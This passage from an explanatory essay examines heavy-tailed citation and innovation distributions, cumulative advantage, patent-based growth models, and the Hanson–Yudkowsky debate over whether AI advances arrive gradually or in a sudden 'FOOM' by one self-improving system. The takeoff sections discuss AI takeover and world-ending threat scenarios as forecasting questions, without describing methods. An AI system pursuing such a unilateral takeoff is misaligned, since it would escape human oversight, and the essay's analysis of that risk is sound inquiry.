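| More than 200 | 2,103 | 2,103 | 1,950 |
| More than 500 | 282 | 291 | 195 |
| More than 1,000 | 64 | 65 | 25 |

The power law fits the most-cited papers better than the lognormal does. Widening the lognormal to σ = 1.4 would give 55 papers above 1,000 citations, but it would worsen the fit above 200 citations by predicting 2,600 papers there. The evidence for a separate power-law tail is therefore suggestive and depends on a small number of papers. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014), a review, however, describes it as well agreed that most of the distribution is lognormal and the tail is a power law.

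*Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) tested for a power law in citations to papers from 1998 to 2002 in the Scopus database, and rejected it in about half of the fields. In most of the other fields, the power law covered less than 1% of papers and usually fitted about as well as the alternatives. *Are the discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions plausible* (2016) compared a lognormal adapted to whole numbers with a "hooked" power law, which bends at low counts, in 23 subjects and found that neither matched the data exactly.

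Computer science may have a heavier tail. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) found a tail index of 1.8 for journal papers and 1.38 for conference papers, and lognormals fitted both tails poorly. The conference estimate is based on the top 260 papers, which gives a standard error of about 0.09, not counting uncertainty about where the tail begins.

### How citations attract citations

Price proposed that the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to get another, which is known as cumulative advantage or preferential attachment. He illustrated it with a game in which every paper starts with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Drawing a red ball earns the paper a citation, and the ball goes back with another red one. Drawing a black ball ends the game for that paper. After n citations, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

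Of 1,000 identical papers, whose citation counts would differ only through luck, about 500 would get at least one citation, 100 at least nine, and ten at least 99. The number of papers with at least n citations is 1,000/(n + 1), a power law with a tail index of 1.

In Price's fuller model, new papers keep appearing, and each new citation goes to a paper with probability proportional to one plus its existing citations. If papers have M citations on average, the tail index is 1 + 1/M. A longer counting period raises M and so makes the tail heavier. For citations counted over three months, one year and five years, Price expected indices of about 5, 2 and 1.2, and measured 4.0, 2.3 and 1.4. The measured index for the technology companies' share prices also depends on how long the researcher waits.

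This mechanism alone does not explain the heavy tail in Redner's 1981 data. Price's power law comes from a mixture of old and new papers, but the papers in Redner's data were all from one year. Papers of the same age that start equal should have an exponential tail, as in Sanditov's linear model. One possible reason for the heavier tail is that the advantage grows faster than the number of citations. *The transition towards immortality* (2013) found that a paper's citation rate is proportional to its number of past citations when it is young, but to roughly the 1.28th power of that number when it is old.

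Another possibility is that papers differ from the start. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combine cumulative advantage with two other influences. Ageing reduces a paper's citation rate as its ideas become familiar. Fitness, λ, represents how strongly other researchers respond to the paper. Under their model, a paper's citations at age t are

30 × (e^(λF(t)) − 1)

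where F(t) rises from 0 at publication to 1 in the distant future. The number 30 stands for the average length of a reference list, and the economists' familiar compound growth explains the exponential: each citation raises the rate at which the next ones arrive. Lifetime citations are 30 × (e^λ − 1). If past citations did not attract new ones, the same calculation would give only 30 × λ:

| Fitness, λ | Lifetime citations without cumulative advantage | With cumulative advantage |
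|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 52 |
| 2 | 60 | 192 |
| 3 | 90 | 573 |
| 4 | 120 | 1,608 |

The best of these four papers has 40% of the total fitness but receives 66% of the citations. Because citations grow exponentially with fitness, a thin-tailed distribution of fitness can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of citations. For example, if the chance of exceeding fitness λ falls as e^(−2λ), lifetime citations have a power-law tail with an index of 2. A forecaster who assumed that scientific quality had the same tail would greatly overestimate how much the best papers differ from the rest.

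The model fits many citation histories well. Wang and colleagues followed papers with a fitness of about 1 from three journals of very different prestige, and the papers' citation counts converged over 20 years. However, the model cannot predict late revivals. It also estimates fitness from the citations themselves, so fitness may include fashion or an author's fame as well as quality.

It is hard to tell how much of the inequality in citations comes from differences in quality and how much from cumulative advantage. If good papers keep attracting citations because they are good, past citations will predict future ones even without cumulative advantage. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) shows that a power-law distribution of fitness is enough to produce a power law in citations. *Ex-ante measure of patent quality reveals intrinsic fitness for citation-network growth* (2019)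 separated the two effects for patents by using signs of quality available when the patents were granted. Allowing for quality reduced the estimated exponent of cumulative advantage by about 20% to 30% in the long run, so part of the apparent advantage was a difference in quality.

Cumulative advantage can work even if authors do not know citation counts. If they find some papers through other papers' reference lists, papers that already appear in many lists are easier to find. *Nonuniversal power law scaling in the probability distribution of scientific citations* (2010) shows that this produces a power-law tail in the citation distribution, whose index depends on how often authors find papers this way.

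Small changes in the mechanism can also change the shape of the tail. Redner noted in 2005 that a citation rate exactly proportional to past citations gives a power law, while one that rises very slightly more slowly gives a lognormal. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) obtains a lognormal by combining cumulative advantage with growth in the number of papers. Evidence for cumulative advantage therefore does not show whether citations follow a power law or a lognormal.

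### Do citations measure worth?

Redner calls citations "merely an approximate proxy for scientific quality", since a paper can attract many for dubious reasons. Citations can also arrive decades after publication, so an early count can understate a paper's influence. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete received 36 citations from the *Physical Review* journals before 1980 and 456 more by June 2003, as quantum information became a popular subject.

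Biswas and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Does Excellence Correspond to Universal Inequality Level?*, found that citations are more unequally divided among the papers of Nobel laureates than among those of other researchers. This is consistent with laureates having written a few exceptional papers, but a prize can also draw citations to the work it honours.

*Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) measures the same kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers have equally many citations and close to 1 if one paper has nearly all of them. The coefficient averaged 0.81 for a group of leading scientists. The top 10% of a scientist's papers received 71% of the citations, and the top 1% received 30%. A lognormal with a log spread of 1.85 gives nearly the same figures. The spread is wider than in the field-by-field data partly because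 a scientist's papers differ in age.

A paper's economic value is harder to check because the paper has no owner who collects its returns. Patents offer indirect evidence that citations are only weakly linked to economic value. Among patents from the same company and year, those with more citations had hardly any more stock-market value. Financial returns also have a much heavier tail than citations. Citations are therefore better evidence of how unequal scientific attention is than of how unequal the benefits are.

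### Inequality in recent computer science

Citations in computer science have become more unequal since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. The Gini coefficient of citations made each year rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. If citations were lognormal, that rise would mean that the standard deviation of their natural log grew from 1.19 to 1.44, and that the share of citations going to the most-cited tenth of papers grew from 46% to 56%.

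Lu and colleagues attribute the rise in citation inequality to researchers crowding into the dominant approach. The Gini coefficient of the keywords in paper abstracts also rose, from 0.26 to 0.33, after decades with little change. But AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period, which could also have raised citation inequality if citations are more unequal among AI papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that AI papers had more unequal citations in every scientific field it examined. About 20% of AI papers received 80% of the citations, which corresponds to a lognormal distribution with a log spread of about 1.7.

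The Gini coefficient can rise without the upper tail getting heavier, because it also rises when researchers publish more papers that hardly anyone cites. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) found a growing share of such papers at conferences on language processing after 2022. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the citation gap between the top papers and the rest was unusually large from 2014 to 2017 but smaller after 2020. Newer papers have had less time to accumulate citations, which may explain some of that change.

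Inequality also depends on which papers researchers include. At ten computing conferences covered by *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), each conference's ten most successful papers, about a fifth of those accepted, received 47% of its citations on average. These conferences had already rejected many weaker submissions, which probably reduces the inequality.

Machine-learning researchers often share their work as preprints, before or instead of formal publication. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (Miura and Sakata, 2025) compared preprints in 17 fields, including computer science, with journals of similar age and average citations. Citations to preprints were more unequal in every field. Explaining the overall inequality among preprints by cumulative advantage, in which papers with more citations attract more new ones, would require an exponent of about 1.3,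 but the measured exponent was below 1.

The authors' reputations seemed to matter more. Researchers whose journal articles were highly cited led their peers by even more in citations to preprints. Miura and Sakata suggest that readers are more cautious about citing preprints by researchers they haven't heard of. If so, some of the extra inequality comes from readers using an author's reputation as a substitute for peer review, and would exist even if the ideas were no more unequal.

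## The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over large advances in AI

In 2018 Robin Hanson proposed using citations to help settle a dispute about AI that began in 2008, when he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each technology helps people invent the next, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours, mainly by improving itself. He called this "FOOM", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

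The size of individual advances affects both whether one team can leave its rivals behind and how much warning people would get. Hanson explained the second effect in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Suppose human-level AI needs a single breakthrough, which takes 200 years to arrive on average. The chance that it arrives next year is then 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead needs 100 equal steps, which arrive at random every two years on average, the expected wait is still 200 years. But the standard deviation of the wait is then only 200/√100, or 20 years, so there is practically no chance of an early surprise.

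### Many small innovations

Hanson argues from research on innovation in general, which he reads as showing that most of the value comes from many small innovations. He thinks computer science and AI have followed the same pattern so far, and that anyone who expects AI to be different needs evidence. He acknowledges exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

Hanson told AI Impacts that the speed or efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work well, which spreads out their benefits. He expects intelligence to improve in the same way, because he thinks it depends on many tools, most of them fairly specialised. One better tool would improve only part of the system.

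This is compatible with the patent data, in which the top tenth of patents usually holds more than half of the value, because the top tenth of a large field still contains thousands of inventions. If a field produces 50,000 inventions whose values are lognormal with σ = 2, the top tenth contains 5,000 inventions and holds 76% of the value, while the best invention typically holds only about 1%. The field can therefore progress smoothly even though most of its inventions contribute almost nothing.

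This explanation works only if there are many inventions and their values have a finite mean. With the same σ but only 20 inventions, the best one typically accounts for nearly 40% of the total value. With a tail index of 0.7, as Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for financial returns, the mean is infinite, and the best invention accounts for roughly a third of the total however many there are. A forecaster applying Hanson's argument to AI therefore needs to know how many separate improvements contribute to progress and how unequal they are.

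### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It was superhuman after three days and stronger than all earlier versions of AlphaGo, although its design was simpler. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that this was evidence for his side.

As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought an AI system's basic design, or "architecture", mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. One laboratory built it without needing a large market of suppliers.

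The speed of progress also impressed Yudkowsky. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's main argument for FOOM had been that AI would improve itself, but these programs did not redesign themselves. A better and simpler design was enough to produce this gain.

Yudkowsky had similarly argued that humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to a better brain design. Hanson replied that the advantage looked like a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture.

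Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is unusually suitable for this kind of learning, because a program can create its own practice games. But humans had taken centuries to learn the game. If Hanson's new argument was that the real world is much harder to learn about than Go, Yudkowsky wanted people to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

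### How much one result should count

Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed, and that AlphaGo Zero shouldn't much change estimates of AI progress either. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He later told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was "a lump", but no more out of line than other large advances in the previous 70 years of computing.

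A calculation with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI advances have a log spread of 1.5 or 2, then learns of an advance more than 100 times as large as the median:

| What the person learns | Chance if σ = 1.5 | Chance if σ = 2 | New probability that σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advance, picked at random, is that large | 0.11% | 1.1% | 91% |
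| At least one of 1,000 advances is that large | 66% | nearly 100% | 60% |
| At least two of 1,000 advances are that large | 29% | nearly 100% | 78% |

A randomly chosen advance of this size would be strong evidence for the wider distribution. But people discussed AlphaGo Zero because it was one of the most striking results in years, so the second row is closer to the real situation. Hanson is right that a result selected this way should change the estimate only a little.

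But the earthquake comparison answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument. His point about discarding human knowledge is about how AI systems become capable, and we can learn something about that from a single clear example. The Go example shows that accumulated human knowledge was unnecessary in that game, but it may still be necessary elsewhere.

### The citation test

Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". One of Hanson's answers, in 2018, was to compare citations across fields. He reasoned that bigger advances should receive more citations, and that the distribution of citations is very similar across fields. If machine learning progresses through unusually large advances, its citations should therefore be more unequal than those of other fields. Hanson thought there was already enough data to check this, even if machine learning had only begun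 to differ five years earlier, and he expected to find little difference.

A fair test would compare machine-learning papers with papers from other fields in the same year, adjust for each field's average, and treat uncited papers the same way. The existing evidence only partly meets these conditions. Cybernetics papers from 1999 matched the common citation curve but were published long before the recent progress in machine learning.

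Later evidence is less favourable to Hanson. Computer-science conference papers had an unusually heavy tail, and citations in computer science became more unequal after 2017. But if inequality rose because researchers crowded into one approach, as Lu and colleagues think, it could have risen without advances becoming larger.

Another study found that 20% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If 47% of papers have no citations, as in Redner's 1981 data, and the rest follow the usual lognormal with σ = 1.14, the top 20% of all papers would receive 80% of the citations without any unusual inequality among the cited papers. The evidence so far suggests that citations may be somewhat more unequal in machine learning than in other fields, but it doesn't show that the advances themselves are larger.

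Hanson also noted that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose the three best advances have sizes of 3, 2 and 1 in one field and 10,000, 100 and 1 in another. If the best paper in any field gets 200 citations, the second 80 and the third 30, the two fields will have identical citation counts. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that the size distribution of advances varies greatly between fields.

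He suggested looking at patent values too. In the French renewal data, patent values differed more between fields than the similar citation curves would suggest, but European Patent Office data showed almost no gap between drugs and electronics. Together, these results only hint that fields differ in ways citations don't show.

Even without the rank effect, citations may understate the largest advances. Financial returns from inventions have a much heavier tail than patent citations do, and companies can keep valuable algorithms secret, which prevents others from citing them. Finding ordinary citation inequality in machine learning would therefore only weakly support Hanson.

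### Small steps and sudden thresholds

A reader of Hanson's post raised a different objection, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. Building it took many small improvements, none of which produced a working bomb alone, but together they suddenly raised the explosive yield from nothing to the equivalent of 22 kilotons of TNT. If AI works the same way, its abilities could jump even if every advance behind them is small.

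Yudkowsky now makes a similar argument. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an online supplement that includes *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which answers "Probably." It accepts that some measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, look smooth, but argues that smooth progress can have sudden effects. Its example is a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each neutron leads to more or less than one new neutron on average. Starting from a thousand neutrons, an average of 0.99 leaves practically none after 1,000 generations, while an average of 1.01 produces about 21 million.

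The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a well-documented threshold of this kind. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed therefore appeared all at once in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

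People could have predicted the jump from the separate trends in speed and range. Thresholds in AI are harder to predict because nobody knows exactly which abilities are missing or how much improvement they require. Knowing the distribution of compute-efficiency gains does not solve this problem, because even if every algorithm saves only 10% of the computation, one more saving might be enough to make a new ability work. A sudden new ability therefore does not prove that someone has found an unusually large algorithmic improvement.

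### Jumps in historical technology trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, examined how often technologies jumped far ahead of their past trends. It covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length, explosives and deaths from syphilis, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, the increase equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, so the jump is 95 years.

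They called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and they called it "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 |
| Large and robust jumps | 14 |
| Trends with a large and robust jump | 12 |
| Events that caused the large and robust jumps | 10 |

The ten events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures. On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress. This is roughly what Hanson would expect, though some of the remaining progress came from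 smaller or less clear jumps.

The researchers chose trends they thought might contain large jumps, so AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Some trends covered only short periods, so the researchers may have missed jumps outside them. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought.

Measuring jumps in years makes them look bigger in slow-moving fields. The tallest structures took about 7,000 years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. The 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser was therefore more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, although it was only about five times as tall as anything before it. In a field that improves tenfold every year, a sudden hundredfold improvement would count as only two years of progress. AI could therefore advance enormously without a "large" jump by this definition.

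How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of its time also depends on the choice of trend line. It was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a steeper-than-exponential curve, which fitted the earlier warships better.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as size, with an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years across 16 trends, compared with 0.7 across the other 22. A designer can improve one feature by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than earlier ships but lost money for years, and nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram but were not clearly cheaper per unit of explosive power. A sudden gain on one AI benchmark may likewise overstate how much AI has improved at what people want from it.

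Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved steadily between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, but the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. Two trends are too few to show that progress in AI is unusually smooth.

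Advances may not be independent draws from a fixed distribution. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, researchers found the first of a new family of superconductors in 1986 and several better ones within two years. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a big advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

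### The two positions since the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with what happened in roughly the 15 years after the debate began, and slightly favours Hanson. But Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to build AI from a huge hand-written database of facts, which Hanson thought promising. He was also right that AI was likely to come before computer simulations of whole human brains.

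Hanson was right that AI systems would come to share similar designs, which makes it easier for one team to use another's improvements. Even a very large advance gives its discoverer only a brief lead if everyone can copy it. Hanson also put more emphasis on computing power, while Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, might run a mind as intelligent as a human's. But AlexNet depended on graphics chips that let its creators train a much larger network than before, and the computation used to train leading systems then doubled about every six months until 2020.

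Yudkowsky's main conclusion had not changed by 2025. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk of his book with Soares, describes roughly the first two-thirds of the book as the same basic story that he and others told between 2005 and 2008. However, the argument about thresholds in the book's online supplement makes his case less dependent on large individual advances, since a smooth trend might be enough.

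Hanson argued in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that a sudden takeoff by one AI system was unlikely because innovation is rarely lumpy enough. Later that year, he told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations greatly improving a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. On a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania in the early 2020s, he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. His estimate may have changed since the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

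## Growth models in which ideas are draws from a Pareto distribution

A new technique is useful only if it beats the one people already have, so the size of an advance depends on both the existing technique and the new idea. For example, an engine design that would have been a breakthrough in 1800 would be worthless today. Hanson's comparison of AI advances with earthquakes leaves this out because it treats each advance as a separate event.

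In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum built a model of economic growth around this fact to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment had grown sixfold.

### The best of many ideas

In the model, researchers have ideas at random times, and each idea is a new way to make one product. The idea's productivity is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. If the idea is more productive than every earlier one for that product, the researcher patents it and producers adopt it; otherwise, nobody uses it.

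If productivity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and tail index α, one idea in N exceeds N^(1/α), so the best of N ideas is typically near that level. This α describes the productivity of techniques, so it may differ from the index of about 0.7 that Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for financial returns.

An idea that beats all earlier ones is a record. After n ideas, each is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. This holds for any continuous distribution. The expected number of records among the first n ideas is therefore

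1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.58

The size of a record does depend on the distribution. If the previous best is x, the chance that a new record is at least y times as good is

(xy)^(−α) / x^(−α) = y^(−α)

The x cancels, so the distribution of proportional steps is the same at every stage of progress. An earlier version of the work, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property.

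With α = 5, about 62% of records beat the previous best by at least 10%, one in 32 at least doubles it (2^5 = 32), and one in 100,000 is at least ten times as large. The median improvement is 15%. *Innovation as a search process*, a short exposition of Kortum's model, derives the formula for the mean improvement, 1/(α − 1), which gives 25%.

| Ideas tried | Expected records | Typical best, α = 5 |
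|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 15.8 |

Successive improvements multiply, so their logarithms add up. The logarithm of a Pareto step follows an exponential distribution. A lower α makes all the logarithmic steps larger in the same proportion, so the largest tenth of steps contribute 33% of the total whatever the value of α. Progress is therefore fairly smooth once there have been many records, but a single product has only about 14 records in its first million ideas.

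### Why growth needs more and more research

Doubling the value of the best technique takes 2^α times as many ideas, or 32 times as many when α = 5. If researchers try 1,000 ideas every year, the best technique's value reaches about 4 in the first year, 8 after 32 years and 16 after 1,024 years. Growth becomes extremely slow but never stops.

For productivity to grow at a steady rate, the total number of ideas tried must also grow at a steady rate:

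growth of productivity = growth of cumulative research / α

With α = 5, cumulative research must grow 5% a year to raise productivity 1% a year. The number of new records each year stays constant because the growing number of ideas exactly offsets the falling chance that any one of them is a record. This is how Kortum explains why patenting stayed flat while research grew rapidly.

The same equation gives an estimate of α. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in US industry grew by 3.6% a year between 1957 and 1989, and Kortum compared this with two measures of productivity growth. The table also includes an estimate based on statistical studies of how much research raises productivity:

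| Evidence | Implied α | Records that at least double the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing productivity, up 2.0% a year | 1.8 | 29% |
| Private business productivity, up 1.3% a year | 2.8 | 15% |
| Statistical studies of research and productivity | usually above 10 | under 0.1% |

The first two estimates assume that research caused all productivity growth. If much of the growth had other causes, the true α is higher. Kortum found that an α of 10 to 20 came closest to explaining how much the United States spends on research, while an α of 2.8 predicted at least four times too much. But with an α that high, industrial research would account for only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

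Kortum also suggested a way to keep a lower α. In the model, inventors lose profits only when someone finds a better technique, but imitation also reduces real inventors' profits and so makes research less rewarding. Patent renewal records support this explanation. The model implies that about 3.6% of patents lose their value each year, but owners in Germany, France and Britain let more than 10% lapse each year. The evidence is therefore consistent with an α from about 2 to 20.

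### Thinner tails

If productivity follows a distribution with a thinner tail than the Pareto, new records bring smaller percentage gains as technology advances. Under an exponential distribution, each record beats the last by the same absolute amount on average. An improvement of 1 is a 50% gain when the best technique is at 2, but only a 5% gain when it is at 20.

The difference becomes clear over a large number of ideas. This is how much better the best technique typically becomes when the number of ideas rises a thousandfold:

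| Distribution of ideas | From 1,000 to 1 million | From 1 million to 1 billion | From 1 billion to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 5 | 4.0 times | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 5.3 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Exponential | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

The lognormal first outpaces this Pareto and then falls behind. After 1,000 ideas, about one in 13 new lognormal records at least doubles the previous best, compared with about one in 39 after a million ideas. A field with lognormal ideas could therefore progress in large jumps when young and more smoothly as it ages, even though the distribution of ideas never changes.

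### Jones's recipes

Kortum's argument seems to require a Pareto tail for steady growth. Jones (2023) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that thinner tails also allow steady growth if the number of ideas grows fast enough, and that combining existing ideas could make it grow that fast.

In Jones's model, an idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, 20 about a million and 40 about a trillion. Most are useless, like the economist George Akerlof's example of chicken ice cream, but only the best one matters.

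Jones proves a general version of the 1/n rule to find how good the best recipe is. After K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. For an exponential distribution, the best recipe's productivity is therefore proportional to ln(K). With N ingredients, K = 2^N and ln(K) is 0.69 × N, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the productivity of the best recipe. If researchers add 1% more ingredients each year than the year before, productivity eventually grows by 1% a year too.

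Other thin-tailed distributions also give steady growth. With normally distributed productivity, the growth rate is half that of the number of ingredients. A lognormal tail is heavy enough to keep growth accelerating, and a Pareto tail makes it accelerate even more. Steady growth with lognormal ideas requires the number of draws to grow faster than exponentially but more slowly than the number of recipes.

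In Jones's model, many small steps produce smooth progress. With exponential draws, the average record is about 7% better than the previous one when there are 20 ingredients, 3.6% better when there are 40 and 0.14% better when there are 1,000. The economy keeps growing as these steps shrink because records become more frequent. Steady growth in total productivity can therefore occur whether individual steps stay the same size or become very small.

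Patent counts offer a way to choose between the models, because Kortum's predicts a constant flow of improvements and Jones's predicts a growing one. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. In 2019 they received 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Jones calculates that if patents were still proportional improvements of the same average size, US economic growth should have risen eightfold, which it did not.

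Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which other economists had identified by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones. Their yearly number rose more than twentyfold over the century, although it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980. Patents also grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the main legal changes. These counts are good evidence against a constant flow of patents, but weaker evidence that improvements are shrinking, because nobody measured the size of each improvement.

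If proportional steps shrink towards zero in the thin-tailed model, so do the productivity differences between firms using techniques from different points in the sequence. Differences between real firms persist, and Jones accepts that the model needs another explanation for them. It is also unclear how researchers could evaluate trillions of recipes. Jones suggests that they dismiss most of them immediately, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves.

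### Falling research productivity

Both models imply that a given number of researchers will produce less and less growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this in almost every case it examined. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. At that pace, the US must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

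Kortum's model predicts how fast this decline should be. Growth per researcher is inversely proportional to cumulative research, which rises with the α-th power of productivity. Each doubling of productivity therefore divides research productivity by 2^α. Bloom and colleagues estimate the same exponent, which they call β, without assuming that ideas are random draws. If Kortum's model is right and the distribution of ideas is fixed, β equals α:

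| What improved | β | Records that at least double the previous best, if α = β |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 0.7–4% |
| US economy | 3.4 | 9% |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 47% |
| Chip density | 0.2 | 87% |

The β of 0.2 for chips cannot plausibly be a tail index. If α were 0.2, half of all new records would be more than 32 times as good as the previous best, but chip density grew steadily by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. One of the estimates for cotton is negative, because research productivity rose, and a tail index cannot be negative. β must therefore also reflect something besides the tail index, and the obvious candidate is that the distribution of ideas improves over time.

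### A distribution that moves

Kortum's 1994 model assumes that researchers keep drawing from the same distribution however much they have learned, but a chip designer doesn't start by considering vacuum tubes. Kortum's 1997 article allows research to improve the distribution. *Innovation as a search process* shows a simple way to do this, by making the productivity of the worst new idea rise in proportion to that of the best existing technique. A constant number of researchers then finds records at a constant rate, and growth doesn't slow down.

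An intermediate case shows why β is a poor guide to α. Let A be the productivity of the best technique, and suppose that the worst new idea has a productivity of A^s, where s is between 0 (no learning) and 1 (complete learning). The chance that a new idea beats the best is

(A^s / A)^α = A^(−α(1 − s))

Research productivity now falls with the exponent β = α(1 − s). If s is 0.96, an α of 5 gives a β of 0.2, the figure for chips. One record in 32 doubles the previous best, as it does without learning. We can therefore infer little about the size of individual advances from the slowdown in growth unless we also know how much researchers learn about where to search.

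Recent work disputes how much of the slowdown comes from ideas being harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that US firms' patents per unit of research input are increasing, whereas a fixed distribution implies that they should fall. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and concludes that new ideas made rivals' technologies obsolete faster. If so, part of the measured β reflects competition between firms, and β overstates how much harder good ideas are to find.

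The distribution may also improve in bursts instead of gradually. In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2012), a major advance such as the transistor opens a new "technology cluster". Each follow-up invention by another firm is then smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, until another major advance arrives. If the factor is 0.8, an improvement of 10% is followed by improvements of 8%, 6.4% and 5.1%. A forecaster would therefore need to know how long ago the last major advance occurred, whereas in Kortum's model this doesn't affect the size of the next record.

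Research topics seem to go through a similar cycle. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 300,000 economics articles into 90 topics and found that a topic's share of publications tends to rise, peak and decline as newer topics replace it. In AI, Lu and colleagues find that each breakthrough from AlexNet to large language models increased the number of ideas the field could support, but that researchers then exhausted them faster than before. Both studies rely on publications, so they show which topics researchers worked on more clearly than how good the remaining ideas were.

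### Ideas that are not independent

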